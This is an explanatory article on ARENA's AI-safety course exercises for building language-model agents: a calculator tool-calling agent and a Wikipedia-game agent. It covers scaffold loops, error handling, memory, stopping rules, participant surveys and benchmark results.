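# ARENA's exercises on building language model agents: the arithmetic agent and the Wikipedia game

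## What the exercises are and where they sit in the ARENA course

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a machine learning bootcamp for people who want to do technical work on AI safety. It runs in person in London for four or five weeks at a time, and ARENA expected about 30 participants for its ninth run, in October and November 2026. The exercises are also free online, where many more people work through them alone or in local groups. Chapter 3 of the course covers evaluations of large language models, and section 3.4 covers agents. In that section, learners build an agent that does arithmetic with the help of a tool and another that plays the Wikipedia game, in which the player has to get from one article to another by following only links. They then try to improve the Wikipedia agent with two methods from the research literature: ReAct, in which the model writes out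 its reasoning before each action, and Reflexion, in which it writes notes on a failed attempt to use in the next one.

This account of the exercises is based on ARENA's reports and on *wikigame-agent*, an independent port of the Wikipedia exercise into a standalone program. It does not draw on the exercise notebook.

### Evaluations, agents and scaffolds

An evaluation tests what a language model can do or tends to do. It consists of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a rule for scoring the output.

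On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, carries out the actions its output requests, and feeds the results back to it as text. That program is called the scaffold, and it includes the prompts, the tools, any memory kept between steps, and the rules for when to stop. Some writers call it a harness. Arena, an organisation unrelated to ARENA, tested 21 combinations of model and harness in autumn 2026 to measure how the harness affects the performance and cost of coding agents. A tool call is a structured request by the model for the scaffold to run a named function with given arguments, such as multiply with 37 and 481. Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task, for instance through better prompts or tools.

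### Why evaluators test agents as well as bare models

For some years, the standard test of a language model looked much like a school exam. The RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* traces the change from prompts with a few worked examples to "agentic sandboxes", closed environments in which a model can act. In between, evaluators asked chat models multiple-choice questions and took a single letter as the answer. Such tests are inexpensive, anyone can score them, and they suit questions about what a model knows.

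Tests made only of single answers are poorly suited to measuring what a model can get done. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could find a weakness in a badly configured server. A multiple-choice question can test whether the model picks the right command from four options. Given a terminal, the same model can run the command, read the error message, notice that it had the wrong software version in mind and run something else. A single answer leaves no room for these steps, so the test may underestimate the model's abilities. It can also overestimate them, because a model that gets each step right separately may still fail when it has to take forty in a row.

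The Wikipedia game is a harmless way to see this second problem. *LLM-WikiRace* (2026) turns the game into a benchmark for planning. The agent sees only the page it is on and has a fixed budget of steps. One early mistake can take it far from the target, and it then has to notice and change course. A question such as "which of these four articles is closest to the goal?" would test the model's knowledge of how subjects connect, but not its ability to recover from a mistake.

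Safety evaluators have another reason to care about agents, because many of the harms they worry about would take a long series of actions. ARENA's stated aim for the week is for participants to learn to build evaluations of alignment and of dangerous capabilities "in multiple-choice and agentic settings", and this wording has stayed the same from the first run of the week to the most recent report. Agent tests are slower and noisier than an exam, and their scores are harder to interpret because they depend on both the model and the scaffold.

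### From writing questions to building agents

The chapter has five sets of exercises. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, lists them in order as evaluation design, dataset generation, Inspect, agents and AI control. Kaieda was summarising the chapter before starting it, but *ARENA in 12 weeks*, an unofficial study guide, gives the same order. It numbers the sets 3.1 to 3.5 and describes 3.3 as running evaluations.

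| Section | What learners do |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Design an evaluation, starting from a threat model |
| 3.2 | Generate its questions, using language models to write them |
| 3.3 | Run it on current models with Inspect |
| 3.4 | Build agents and elicit behaviour from them |
| 3.5 | Study AI control (optional in the bootcamp) |

A threat model, covered in 3.1, describes how a model might cause harm and what capabilities or inclinations it would need to do so. Designers use it to decide what to measure. The pipeline in 3.2 automates question writing, because writing several hundred good questions by hand is slow. Inspect, the subject of 3.3, is an open-source Python library for building and running evaluations. According to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), JJ Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, developed it during a sabbatical with the UK's AI Safety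 Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

By the end of 3.3, a learner has a complete exam-style evaluation. The program sends the model a question, the model returns a letter, and the program checks it against an answer key. The questions are independent of one another, and everything in the test except the model's answers exists before the model runs.

That is no longer true in 3.4, where what the model sees at the fifth step depends on what it did at the first four, so two runs of the same task can diverge early and stay different. The learner also has to write the code that runs between one model output and the next. This code determines which functions the model can call, what text comes back when a call fails, how much of the earlier exchange goes into the next prompt, and how many steps the program runs before it stops. A wrong answer on a multiple-choice test usually means that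 the model did not know the answer or that the question was bad. An agent with a capable model can also fail because a tool returns useless output, so the learner has to read the record of the run to find the cause.

### How the week has changed since 2024

ARENA added evaluations to its course later. According to ARENA, the second run's curriculum drew on a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton, material from a bootcamp by the research organisation Redwood Research, and feedback from the first run. Most of the curriculum covered reinforcement learning and the inner workings of transformers.

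ARENA introduced the evaluations week with its fourth run, on 16 September 2024. It said it added the week because evaluations had become a crucial field of AI safety and the staff knew of no high-quality teaching material on them. The week included work on agents from the start, and participants particularly liked the agentic tests of dangerous capabilities and the first day's conceptual work on threat models. They complained most about bugs in the code. ARENA also concluded that it had been teaching some of the wrong things, and planned to spend less time on prompting models by hand and more on evaluation infrastructure and agentic evaluations.

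A year later, for the September 2025 run, ARENA rebuilt the agents material to work with Inspect, which it now views as "the industry standard for evaluations". Learners therefore build their agents in 3.4 with the library from 3.3, which professional evaluators use. The independent port also runs on Inspect.

In early 2026 the course moved to a new website. The old pages stay up so that links keep working, but ARENA no longer updates them. The AI control material followed in time for the eighth run that summer. Outside groups also teach from the materials. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, for example, takes up to twelve people at a time through selected sections on Saturdays between November 2026 and March 2027. In *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, Zhang (2026) describes working through the course alone and gives it nine out of ten for usefulness and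 enjoyment, but says that the order of sections is sometimes confusing and that studying alone can be isolating.

### What participants reported

ARENA surveys every group, though the survey design has changed. In 2024 it relied mainly on a questionnaire at the end of the programme, plus a separate feedback form for the new evaluations week. Only 12 of the 33 participants filled in that form. Averaged across the week's days, they rated it 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness. These marks are lukewarm, but the other 21 participants may have liked the week more or less.

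Starting with its fifth run, in spring 2025, ARENA surveyed participants before the first day and again on the last, using matching questions answered on a scale of ten. This gives four groups to compare.

| Run | Participants | Confidence in evaluations, before → after | Confidence in designing one, before → after | Estimated time to self-study the week | Chose it as favourite part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
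| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 9.0 | 1.3 weeks | 3 |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 5.2 → 8.7 | 1.5 weeks | 1 |
| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 6.4 → 9.3 | 1.6 weeks | 4 |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 | 1.3 weeks | 1 |

The figure most closely related to section 3.4 is from the eighth run, for which ARENA reported that average confidence in designing and building an agent rose from 4.5 to 8.3.

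The 3.8-point rise shows that these 26 people felt much more able to build an agent at the end of June than they had in May. That has some value, because people who feel able to build something are more likely to try. It does not show that they could build a better agent, since nobody marked an agent before and after. The exercises also may not account for all of the rise. The second survey came at the end of five weeks, after a project week and a lot of time in an office full of AI safety researchers, and people who have just finished a demanding course they enjoyed may well rate themselves higher on everything. Ratings for particular skills in the other weeks also rose, by between 2.6 points for building a simple transformer and 4.7 for implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, so some of the rise for agents could be a general increase in confidence that has nothing to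 do with agents.

The starting ratings are also unreliable, because people who have never built an agent cannot easily judge how badly they would do it. Participants in autumn 2025 said the course had revealed gaps they had not known about, so their first ratings were too generous and the measured gain was too small. ARENA then began asking people at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. In early 2026, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the summer, most said about right, but a significant minority thought they had started too low, which would make the gain look too big, and only two thought they had started too high. The error can therefore run in either direction, and the added question cannot correct for it because the answers are also self-assessments. ARENA calls self-assessment an imperfect measure. It attributed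 the summer group's lower starting scores to the many doctoral candidates from outside AI safety, who were "especially conscious of their room for growth". That explanation is plausible, and it implies that the scores depend on modesty as well as skill.

A control group would help with much of this. Eight of the people ARENA selected for the summer of 2026 could not attend, and giving them the same two surveys over the same weeks would have shown at least roughly how much ratings change without the course. A practical test would help more, in which both groups spend an afternoon building an agent for an unfamiliar task and ARENA counts how often each agent succeeds.

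The week's remaining figures are less favourable. In the summer of 2026 participants thought they could have learned its content on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 2.4 for transformers and interpretability and 3.3 for reinforcement learning. These are guesses, since none of them had tried it, but the estimate has stayed between 1.3 and 1.6 weeks in every run since 2024, and ARENA accepts that people could have learned a good deal of the material by themselves. One participant in 26 named the week as a favourite, but this is weak evidence that the others disliked it, because each person had a single vote and a week that everybody ranked second would have received none. Several of those who criticised the week also said that ARENA should keep it.

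Participants who criticized the exercises said they felt less polished than those of earlier weeks and gave less immediate feedback on whether the work was on track. Some participants wanted more guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Both complaints are particularly relevant to the agents section. A test can immediately show whether a function multiplies two matrices correctly, but an agent can run without errors and still lose the game. If a learner changes the prompt and the agent then wins, the learner can't tell from one game whether the change made any difference.

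## The arithmetic agent: how a model calls a tool

The arithmetic agent, a language model with a calculator, is the simpler of the two agents that learners build in section 3.4. Lambert's lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, also from the RLHF Book course, traces tool use from calculators to today's coding agents, which chain many calls together. In both, the model writes a request and the scaffold carries it out.

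### One cycle

The scaffold first sends the model the task and a description of each tool. A calculator's description might look like this (the code and messages here are illustrations, not ARENA's own):

```
name:         calculate
description:  Do one arithmetic operation on two whole numbers.
arguments:    operation   one of "add", "subtract", "multiply", "divide"
              a           whole number
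              b           whole number
```

The model works from this description and never sees the function's code. OpenAI's *Function calling* suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the description. It also advises developers to define arguments so that a model cannot make an invalid call, which is why the description allows only four operations. Descriptions count towards the length of the prompt, and the developer pays for them as input.

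When the model calls the tool, the model's output contains the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier for the call. The arguments usually come as JSON, a standard text format for labelled values that programs can read easily. The scaffold parses the call, finds the function with that name, runs it and adds the result to the message history, the list of instructions, model outputs and tool results so far. It then sends the updated history to the model, which either answers or makes another call.

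One model output can contain several calls, and the identifiers match each result to its call. LangChain's *INVALID TOOL RESULTS* lists three errors: a call with no result, two results for one call, and a result that matches no call. Model APIs reject a message history that contains any of them.

In pseudocode, the whole agent takes ten lines:

```
history = [instructions, task]
repeat up to max_turns times:
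    output = model(history, tool_descriptions)
    add output to history
    if output contains no tool calls:
        return output.text
    for each call in output.tool_calls:
        result = run_tool(call.name, call.arguments)   # errors come back as text
        add (call.id, result) to history
return "stopped: turn limit reached"
```

### A worked example

Suppose the task is to multiply 3,847 by 926. Each row of the table adds to the history and leaves the earlier entries in place.

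| Step | What the scaffold adds to the history | Entries so far |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold starts the run | Instructions to use the calculator, and the question "What is 3,847 × 926?" | 2 |
| The model requests a calculation | Call c1: calculate, with operation = "multiply", a = 3847, b = 926 | 3 |
| The scaffold runs the function | Result for c1: 3562322 | 4 |
| The model answers | "3,847 × 926 = 3,562,322" | 5 |

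The scaffold ran the model twice, and the model did no multiplication either time. It had to recognise that the question required multiplication, put the right numbers in the right places and copy the result.

### What the loop has to handle

The model might make a malformed call, such as one that leaves out the second number or a bracket in the JSON. It might name a tool that doesn't exist, such as "multiply" when the only tool is "calculate". Even a valid call can fail when the function runs, such as when the model asks to divide by zero. In an ordinary Python program, each of these errors raises an exception, and an uncaught exception ends the run.

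The usual remedy is to catch the exception and put a short message where the result would have gone, such as "Error: cannot divide by zero" or "Error: no tool named multiply; the available tool is calculate". The model can often correct its faulty call, but only if its history shows what went wrong. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an error flag for such results and says that Claude models retry an invalid call two or three times before apologising to the user. If a model leaves out required arguments, Anthropic advises writing a more detailed tool description.

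Some errors should stop the run instead. If the calculator has a bug or its server is down, the model cannot fix the problem by rewording its call, and an evaluator might mistake the broken tool for a weak model. *Custom Tools*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that the institute's Inspect library reports timeouts, permission errors and a few other expected errors to the model, while any unexpected error fails that test item. Division by zero is not among the expected errors, so a learner who wants the model to see it has to catch it inside the tool and raise Inspect's own `ToolError`.

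Other failures raise no exception. The model may skip the calculator and do the arithmetic itself, and the loop above will accept the answer because it treats any output without a tool call as final. If the model correctly answers 12 + 7 this way, that is a failure only if the evaluator wanted to test tool use.

A model can also write that it will use the calculator but not call it, in which case the loop returns that text as the answer. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to consider whether it needed a tool before acting. Its accuracy across their tasks fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described calls in prose and almost never made a valid one. The ready-made agent in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* guards against this by having the model call a `submit()` tool when it has finished. If the model makes no call, the scaffold adds a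 message urging it to continue or submit.

The model can also miscopy a correct result, writing 3,526,322 when the history contains 3562322. The loop cannot detect this, but a scorer that compares the final answer with the correct product will.

Finally, a model may repeat the same failing call forever. Lambert's teaching version of the loop has no turn limit, while a 2025 worked example on Chris Levy's blog stops after ten steps. A single multiplication takes two turns, so ten leaves room for several retries. On longer tasks, a tight limit can make a capable model look weak. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, Inspect still scores a run that reaches its limit, nearly always as incorrect.

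### Why the calculator should not run arbitrary code

Letting the model send a whole expression, such as "(3847 * 926) / 14", saves a turn for each operation, but evaluating it with Python's built-in function `eval` is risky. `eval` is the shortest way to do it, and an example calculator in the documentation of Rustic AI, a framework for building agents, uses it. But `eval` accepts any Python expression, including one that could delete files or read the secret key with which the learner pays for access to the model. Even pure arithmetic can cause trouble, because a tower of powers such as 9\*\*9\*\*9\*\*9 will tie up the computer until it runs out of memory or someone stops it. The model could send a harmful expression without bad intentions, either by mistake or because somebody had planted a line of text in the task.

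The documentation of Argo Proxy, a gateway to language models, gives the general rule: "Never trust function arguments from the LLM". The calculator described above follows it by accepting only two whole numbers and one of four operations. A parser that accepts only digits, brackets and arithmetic signs, and limits the size of the numbers, would also work. If a task needs code, the scaffold should run it in a sandbox with no access to the learner's files. Inspect's Python tool, documented in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool*, uses a sandbox such as a Docker container.

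### Why arithmetic makes a good first exercise

A program can work out the one right answer to any multiplication and compare it with the model's. UK AISI's *Tool Basics* gives about the smallest possible example, with one question ("What is 1 + 1?"), an addition tool, and a scorer that checks for the number 2. A learner can generate thousands of arithmetic questions at any level of difficulty and mark them automatically.

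When an answer is wrong, the record of the run shows where the fault lies. If the call contains the wrong numbers or operation, the model misread the task or the tool description was misleading. If the call is right but the function returns the wrong number, the function has a bug. If the function returns the right number but the scaffold records something else, or files it under another call's identifier, the scaffold has a bug. If the right number is in the history but the final answer differs, the model miscopied it. The record of a Wikipedia game doesn't locate faults with the same certainty, because several links on a page may be reasonable choices.

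### With and without the calculator

A learner can measure what the calculator adds by giving the same model the same questions with and without it. OpenAI's interface and Inspect both have a setting that turns tool calls off, so the rest of the scaffold can stay as it is.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran this comparison on seven models and added a third condition in which the model chose whether to call. They marked each arithmetic answer 1 if it matched exactly and 0 otherwise, and defined the tool's utility on a problem *x* as the difference between the two scores:

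Δ(*x*) = score with tool − score without tool

The value is 1 when the calculator turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it does the reverse, and 0 when it makes no difference. A model that gets 90% right unaided can therefore gain at most ten percentage points, so the questions need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. In one of the test sets, models had to square numbers of up to 40 digits.

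Wu and colleagues found that models usually made no arithmetic errors on plain multiplication when they used the calculator successfully. Results were mixed on word problems with large numbers. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, called the calculator on 97% of them and got 2% right. When the researchers kept its calls on only a fifth of the problems and used its unaided answers for the rest, the score rose to 14%, so most of its calls did harm. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the six open models, got 65% when it could choose whether to use the calculator. One explanation for such limits, from *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), is that a tool makes the calculation exact but the model still has to set up the right one.

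How much a current model needs a calculator depends on the size of the numbers and on whether it can write out its working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) had models answer immediately, and used four-digit multiplications in its main experiments. After ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of them right. For their squaring test, Wu and colleagues chose much longer numbers, averaging 22 digits, because models cannot reliably square them unaided.

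Small models need the calculator for much easier problems. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications of one- to four-digit numbers, and their accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. The wrong answers can be hard to spot. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by only 1.1% on average. In the worked example, an error of that size would make the answer about 39,000 too high or too low, but it would still have the right number of digits.

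Written reasoning closes much of the gap. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* attributes the largest improvement in its results to models trained to reason at length. However, a Gemini model on its high setting used 21.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, as on its minimal setting, and did worse on some tasks. Reasoning also does not remove every error. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and found that a calculator consistently improved the results. A strong model may gain little from a calculator on short multiplications, but the tool is still worth having for long numbers, where it gives an exact answer with very little computation.

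On harder problems, access to a tool can change how models rank, as it did in *MathConstraint* (2026), which tested models on combinatorial problems with and without a sandboxed Python tool. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score rose from 18.5% to 70.5% with the tool, so an evaluator who tested it only without tools would have badly underestimated what it could do.

### What Inspect supplies

Inspect provides most of the components, and UK AISI's *Custom Agents* shows how they fit together. The library changes quickly, so function names in older tutorials may be out of date. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists version 0.3.287 as released on 31 October 2026.

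| Part of the agent | What Inspect supplies | What the learner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Builds it from the Python function's argument types and comments | The wording |
| Message history | Stores the messages and the model's latest output | What to keep when it grows too long |
| Loop | `generate_loop()` runs the model until it stops calling tools | Whether to add other stopping rules |
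| Running the calls | `execute_tools()` runs the functions and returns their results as messages | What each function does |
| Errors | Reports a fixed list of errors to the model | Which other errors the model should see |
| Limits | Turns, messages, tokens, time and cost | The values |
| Scoring | Exact matching of numbers | The questions and correct answers |

An arithmetic agent built with `generate_loop()` needs only a few lines of code, but the learner never sees the loop. Writing the loop by hand around `execute_tools()` takes longer but makes the learner decide what happens at each step. That is useful practice for the Wikipedia agent, whose history soon fills with long pages of text.

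## The Wikipedia game agent: tools, memory and failures

The Wikipedia agent uses the same loop as the arithmetic agent. The game is harder mainly because each move determines which moves the model can make next.

### The game as a search problem

Wikipedia forms a directed graph. Each article is a node and each link is an edge that runs one way: a village's article may link to its country, while the country's article never mentions the village. Ebrahimi, Fuhrman and colleagues (2025), in *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace*, write the graph as *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of articles and *E* the set of links. From an article *v*, the player may move only to the articles that *v* links to:

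N⁺(*v*) = { *w* : (*v*, *w*) ∈ *E* }

A computer with the whole graph in memory could find the shortest route by checking every article one link from the start, then every article two links away, and so on. The player sees only the current page. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (Hickey, Knight and Bishop, 2026) counts 6.9 million articles and 296 million links in English Wikipedia, or about 43 links per article. At that rate, there are about 147 million ways to make five moves, so a player has to judge which links lead towards the goal.

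Researchers have studied how people play the game since 2009, when West, Pineau and Precup published Wikispeedia, an online version with 4,604 articles. They wanted to capture the common-sense knowledge behind players' choices. The public dataset now holds more than 51,000 completed routes. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, people tend to "zoom out" to a broad article with many links, then "home in" on the goal.

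A Wikipedia game can take dozens of model outputs and the tool returns whole articles, whereas a multiplication takes two outputs and the calculator returns a single number. Wiki Arena, a site that races models against each other, compares the game to finding a link in a haystack, and also notes that a player can go back only if the current page links to the previous one.

The value of a move may not show until much later. In one of Hickey and colleagues' games, GPT-4o had to get from "Magic star", an article about a number puzzle, to the choir of St George's Chapel at Windsor Castle. Its second move was to "Religion". The researchers also scored each page's similarity to the goal with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare. By that measure, "Religion" was no closer to the goal than "Magic star", but it led to religious music, Anglican church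 music and choirs, and GPT-4o won in ten moves. The embedding model, playing the same game by always taking the link most similar to the goal, took 41 moves.

### Tools and the link check

*wikigame-agent* gives the model two tools. `get_content` returns the text of the current page, and `move_page` moves to another page. Users can switch on a third, `check_path`, which tests a route without taking it. The model receives the titles of the current page and the goal, but no summary of the goal and no separate list of links. The port's developer chose this to mirror how a person plays. On each new page, the scaffold makes the model call `get_content` before it asks for a move.

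The game also needs a check that each move follows a real link. Without one, the model could ask for the goal straight away and win in one move. In pseudocode, which is an illustration and not the port's own code, the check might look like this:

```
move_page(title):
    target = follow_redirects(title)
    if target is not in links(current_page):
        return "Error: this page has no link to " + title
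    current_page = target
    return "Moved to " + target
```

Wikipedia redirects some titles to others, such as "Accessible computing" to "Computer accessibility", so a check that compares raw titles would reject some legal moves. Many pages also end with collapsed boxes of navigation links, which Hickey and colleagues left out because they are not part of the article's text. If the check accepts those links but `get_content` doesn't show them, the model won't be shown all of its legal moves.

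### A short game

The port's documentation uses the game from "Canada" to "Monty Python" as its example, with a first move to "British Empire". The rest of this game, including the links and the error message, is made up.

| Output | The model's call | What comes back | What the scaffold does with the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_content` | The text of "Canada" | Adds the text |
| 2 | `move_page`, "British Empire" | The move succeeds | Clears it and starts again from the new page |
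| 3 | `get_content` | The text of "British Empire" | Adds the text |
| 4 | `move_page`, "Monty Python" | Error: this page has no link to Monty Python | Keeps the text and adds the error |
| 5 | `move_page`, "United Kingdom" | The move succeeds | Clears it and starts again |
| 6 | `get_content` | The text of "United Kingdom" | Adds the text |
| 7 | `move_page`, "British humour" | The move succeeds | Clears it and starts again |
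| 8 | `get_content` | The text of "British humour" | Adds the text |
| 9 | `move_page`, "Monty Python" | The move succeeds and the game ends | Nothing more to do |

The model produced nine outputs and made four successful moves. At output 5, its context still contained the page and its rejected request, which was enough information to choose again, but by output 6 it contained neither.

### What the agent should remember

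Clearing the history greatly reduces how much text the model has to read. If the agent visits 20 articles of 10,000 tokens each and the scaffold keeps them all, the model reads one article when it picks its first link, two when it picks its second, and 20 when it picks its last. That totals 2.1 million tokens, compared with 200,000 if the scaffold keeps only the current page.

Extra text can also make a model play worse. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) normally shows models only the titles of links. Adding a summary of the current page lowered Llama 3 8B's success rate on medium-difficulty games from 14.0% to 5.3%, but raised Gemma 3 12B's on easy games from 70.5% to 75.5%. The effect therefore depends on the model, and both of these models are small. Hickey and colleagues found in early trials that every chat model they used did better with a shorter list of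 links.

Newer models have similar trouble on a related task. *Wikidata Search Traces* (Langlais, 2026) tested models on questions they had to answer by searching Wikidata, a database of linked facts. gpt-6-luna answered 49 of 100 questions correctly when search results went straight into the prompt, and 61 when a scaffold stored the results outside the prompt and let the model pull out what it needed. The scaffold also let the model group its calls and hand parts of the work to separate model calls, so storage may not account for the whole gain.

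An agent that forgets everything can repeat its mistakes. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a simple agent that always moved to the link whose title was closest in meaning to the goal's. It won 3 of 10 games and reached the 5,000-move limit in the rest, mostly because it kept returning to the same pages. It won all 10 when the program barred it from revisiting pages. This agent always makes the same choice on the same page, so returning to a page once traps it in an endless loop. A language model with a cleared history has a similar problem, because nothing in its context shows that its last choice didn't help.

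With the port's `--notes` option, the scaffold still discards the old pages but keeps a short record of why the model made each move. Version 0.6.1 of *wikigame-agent*, dated 16 May 2026 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages (PyPI, 2026), had three separate agents, only one of which kept such a record. By version 0.7.1, two days later, the developer had replaced the three with a single loop and made the notes optional. A learner can now run the same game with and without notes, changing nothing else.

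Listing the visited pages may not stop the agent from returning to them. Ziomek and colleagues put such a list in every prompt, and Gemini 3 still returned to an earlier page in 86% of hard games. A program can forbid returns, as Hickey and colleagues' does, but then the agent cannot go back after a bad choice, and it loses if it reaches a page whose links all lead to pages it has visited.

### When to stop a game

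*wikigame-agent* stops after 40 moves by default. It also detects when the agent alternates between two pages or cycles through three. The first time this happens, the scaffold sends the model a message to help it break the cycle. The second time, it ends the game and records "cycle" as the reason. A separate limit of 240 messages stops runs that go wrong in other ways.

Ending a game early saves money, but a strict rule would stop some games that the agent would have won. In one of Ziomek and colleagues' games, Gemini 3 had to get from "Luminogram", a kind of photograph, to "Ionides", a family of art collectors. It chose "Athens" from the "Parthenon" page at step 9 and again at step 15. Back at "Parthenon" at step 26, it noted the loop in its reasoning, chose "Ephesus" instead and won within the 30-step limit. A scaffold that ended the game at the second return to "Parthenon" would have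 recorded a loss.

### Failures of the model

Many losing games contain loops. In one, Gemini 3 was trying to reach the Indian village of Rojhuwas, which it correctly placed in the Bawal area of Rewari district. From step 8 to step 30 it moved back and forth between "Bawal" and "Rewari", with a few detours, because neither page linked to the village and the model never settled on another route.

Among the models Ziomek and colleagues tested, those that looped more often won fewer games. Losing itself explains part of this correlation, because a lost game runs for all 30 steps and gives the model more chances to revisit a page. Still, Gemini 3 won every hard game in which it never looped and only 10% of those in which it did.

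Models also lose because of factual errors. Claude Opus 4.5 placed Sječevac, a village in Croatia, in Serbia. It moved between pages on Serbian towns, reached "Croatia" by chance, and went straight back to "Serbia". Gemini 3 placed the village correctly and won the same game in five moves.

Weak models may choose links that do not exist. Hickey and colleagues gave a model up to four more tries after an invalid answer, and if it had made up a title, they reminded it of ten real ones. Llama 3.2 3B still lost many games this way. In a game where the target was the Windsor choir, it wrote that the choir's article mentioned dodecahedrons and the Venus de Milo, though neither was in the summary it had been given. At step 22 it failed to name a link on the page.

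### Failures of the environment

A game can also end because of a failure outside the model. Wikipedia limits how fast a program may request pages, and returns an HTML error page to programs that exceed the limit. The popular Python package `wikipedia` tries to read that page as JSON and crashes. To fix this, the *wikigame-agent* port identifies itself to Wikipedia, waits longer after each failed request before trying again, keeps copies of pages it has already fetched, and reports a clear error if the reply still isn't JSON.

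Hickey and colleagues avoided the problem by downloading Wikipedia, as it asks heavy users to do, and running the games offline. A small share of games still failed because a model provider's content filter blocked a prompt or a request timed out. The researchers recorded these failures separately from the model's mistakes.

If crashes count as losses, the model looks weaker than it is. For a model that would win a share *p* of its games, when a share *c* of games crash at random, the measured success rate is

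*p* × (1 − *c*)

so a true 80% becomes 72% if one game in ten crashes. Crashes are rarely that evenly spread, though. If each page request has a 1% chance of ending the game, about 5% of games with five requests will crash, but 26% of games with thirty. The fault does most damage to the hardest games, and to models that take long routes. Leaving the crashed games out of the count would tilt the result the other way, because more of the easy games would remain. It is better to fix the fault and play those games again.

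Some failures are harder to attribute to either the agent or the game. In its own attempt at Rojhuwas, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a page called "Beri" whose only links were to "Berry", the fruit, and to itself. It chose "Beri" three times. A better player would have left sooner, but a page that links to itself is also a flaw in the game's links.

### How well models play

LLM-WikiRace uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia from June 2025, cut down to 549,232 pages, each reachable from any other by following links. The model has 30 steps to reach the goal. At each step, it is given the current page's title, the goal, the pages visited so far and up to 50 numbered links, and it picks a link by number. The shortest route is 3 or 4 links in the 200 easy games, 5 or 6 in the 150 medium ones, and 7 or 8 in the 100 hard ones.

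| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 66.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5% | 56.0% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.0% | 54.7% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 9.3% | 0.0% |

With only 100 hard games, the six-point gap between the top two models could easily be luck. The program also gives the models some help by keeping only the 50 links closest to the goal when a page has more than 50. Ziomek and colleagues tried keeping only the best link and filling the other places with random links. GPT-5 Mini's score on medium games barely changed, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 53.0% to 33.3%.

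The same researchers gave Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 a set of daily puzzles from a website for human players. All three models won every game, while people won 98.5% of theirs and took, on average, at least one more unnecessary step than the models. These puzzles were easier than the benchmark's easy games, and the people had to choose from every link on the page.

Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute got a different result with older models and random pairs of articles. Nine people played 109 games with a limit of ten minutes each, while the models had a limit of 100 steps. The best models won about as often as the people but took more steps. GPT-4o won 71% of its games, and its wins were on average 22 steps longer than the shortest route. The time limit makes the people look more efficient than they were, because it cut off their longest games. The people also reported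 their own results.

In Ebrahimi and colleagues' comparison, the "LLM" agents were embedding models, which compare titles and do not generate text. The best one won all ten games in an average of 155 moves, while a human expert needed 45. An agent that always moved to the best-connected page, and could not revisit pages, won only two games. An agent that started with well-connected pages and then switched to similar titles won five, so crudely copying the human habit of going to a more general page first did not help. But ten games is a very small sample, and with 5,000 moves allowed, an agent that picked links at random won nine.

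The same model can score very differently from one test to another. The table below shows two models' results across tests, including *Wikipedia Speedrun Benchmark*, a small public leaderboard with 35 games per model.

| Test | Move limit | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (embedding model) | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 5,000 | 100% | not tested |
| *Wikipedia Speedrun Benchmark* | 25 | 89% | 97% |
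| Hickey and colleagues | 100 | 47% | 36% |

GPT-4o mini won 97% of its games on the leaderboard but only about a third in a test on random pairs of pages, even though that test allowed four times as many moves. The leaderboard mostly uses well-known starting points, including "The Beatles" and "Google" in some of its hardest games, while random pairs often have an obscure goal that few pages link to. A success rate therefore means little without the list of games. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also scored 97% on the leaderboard, so its games are too easy to separate the three models.

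The newest models in any of these tests are Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well have beaten the early 2026 score of 29% on hard games.

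## ReAct, Reflexion and the measurement of elicited capability

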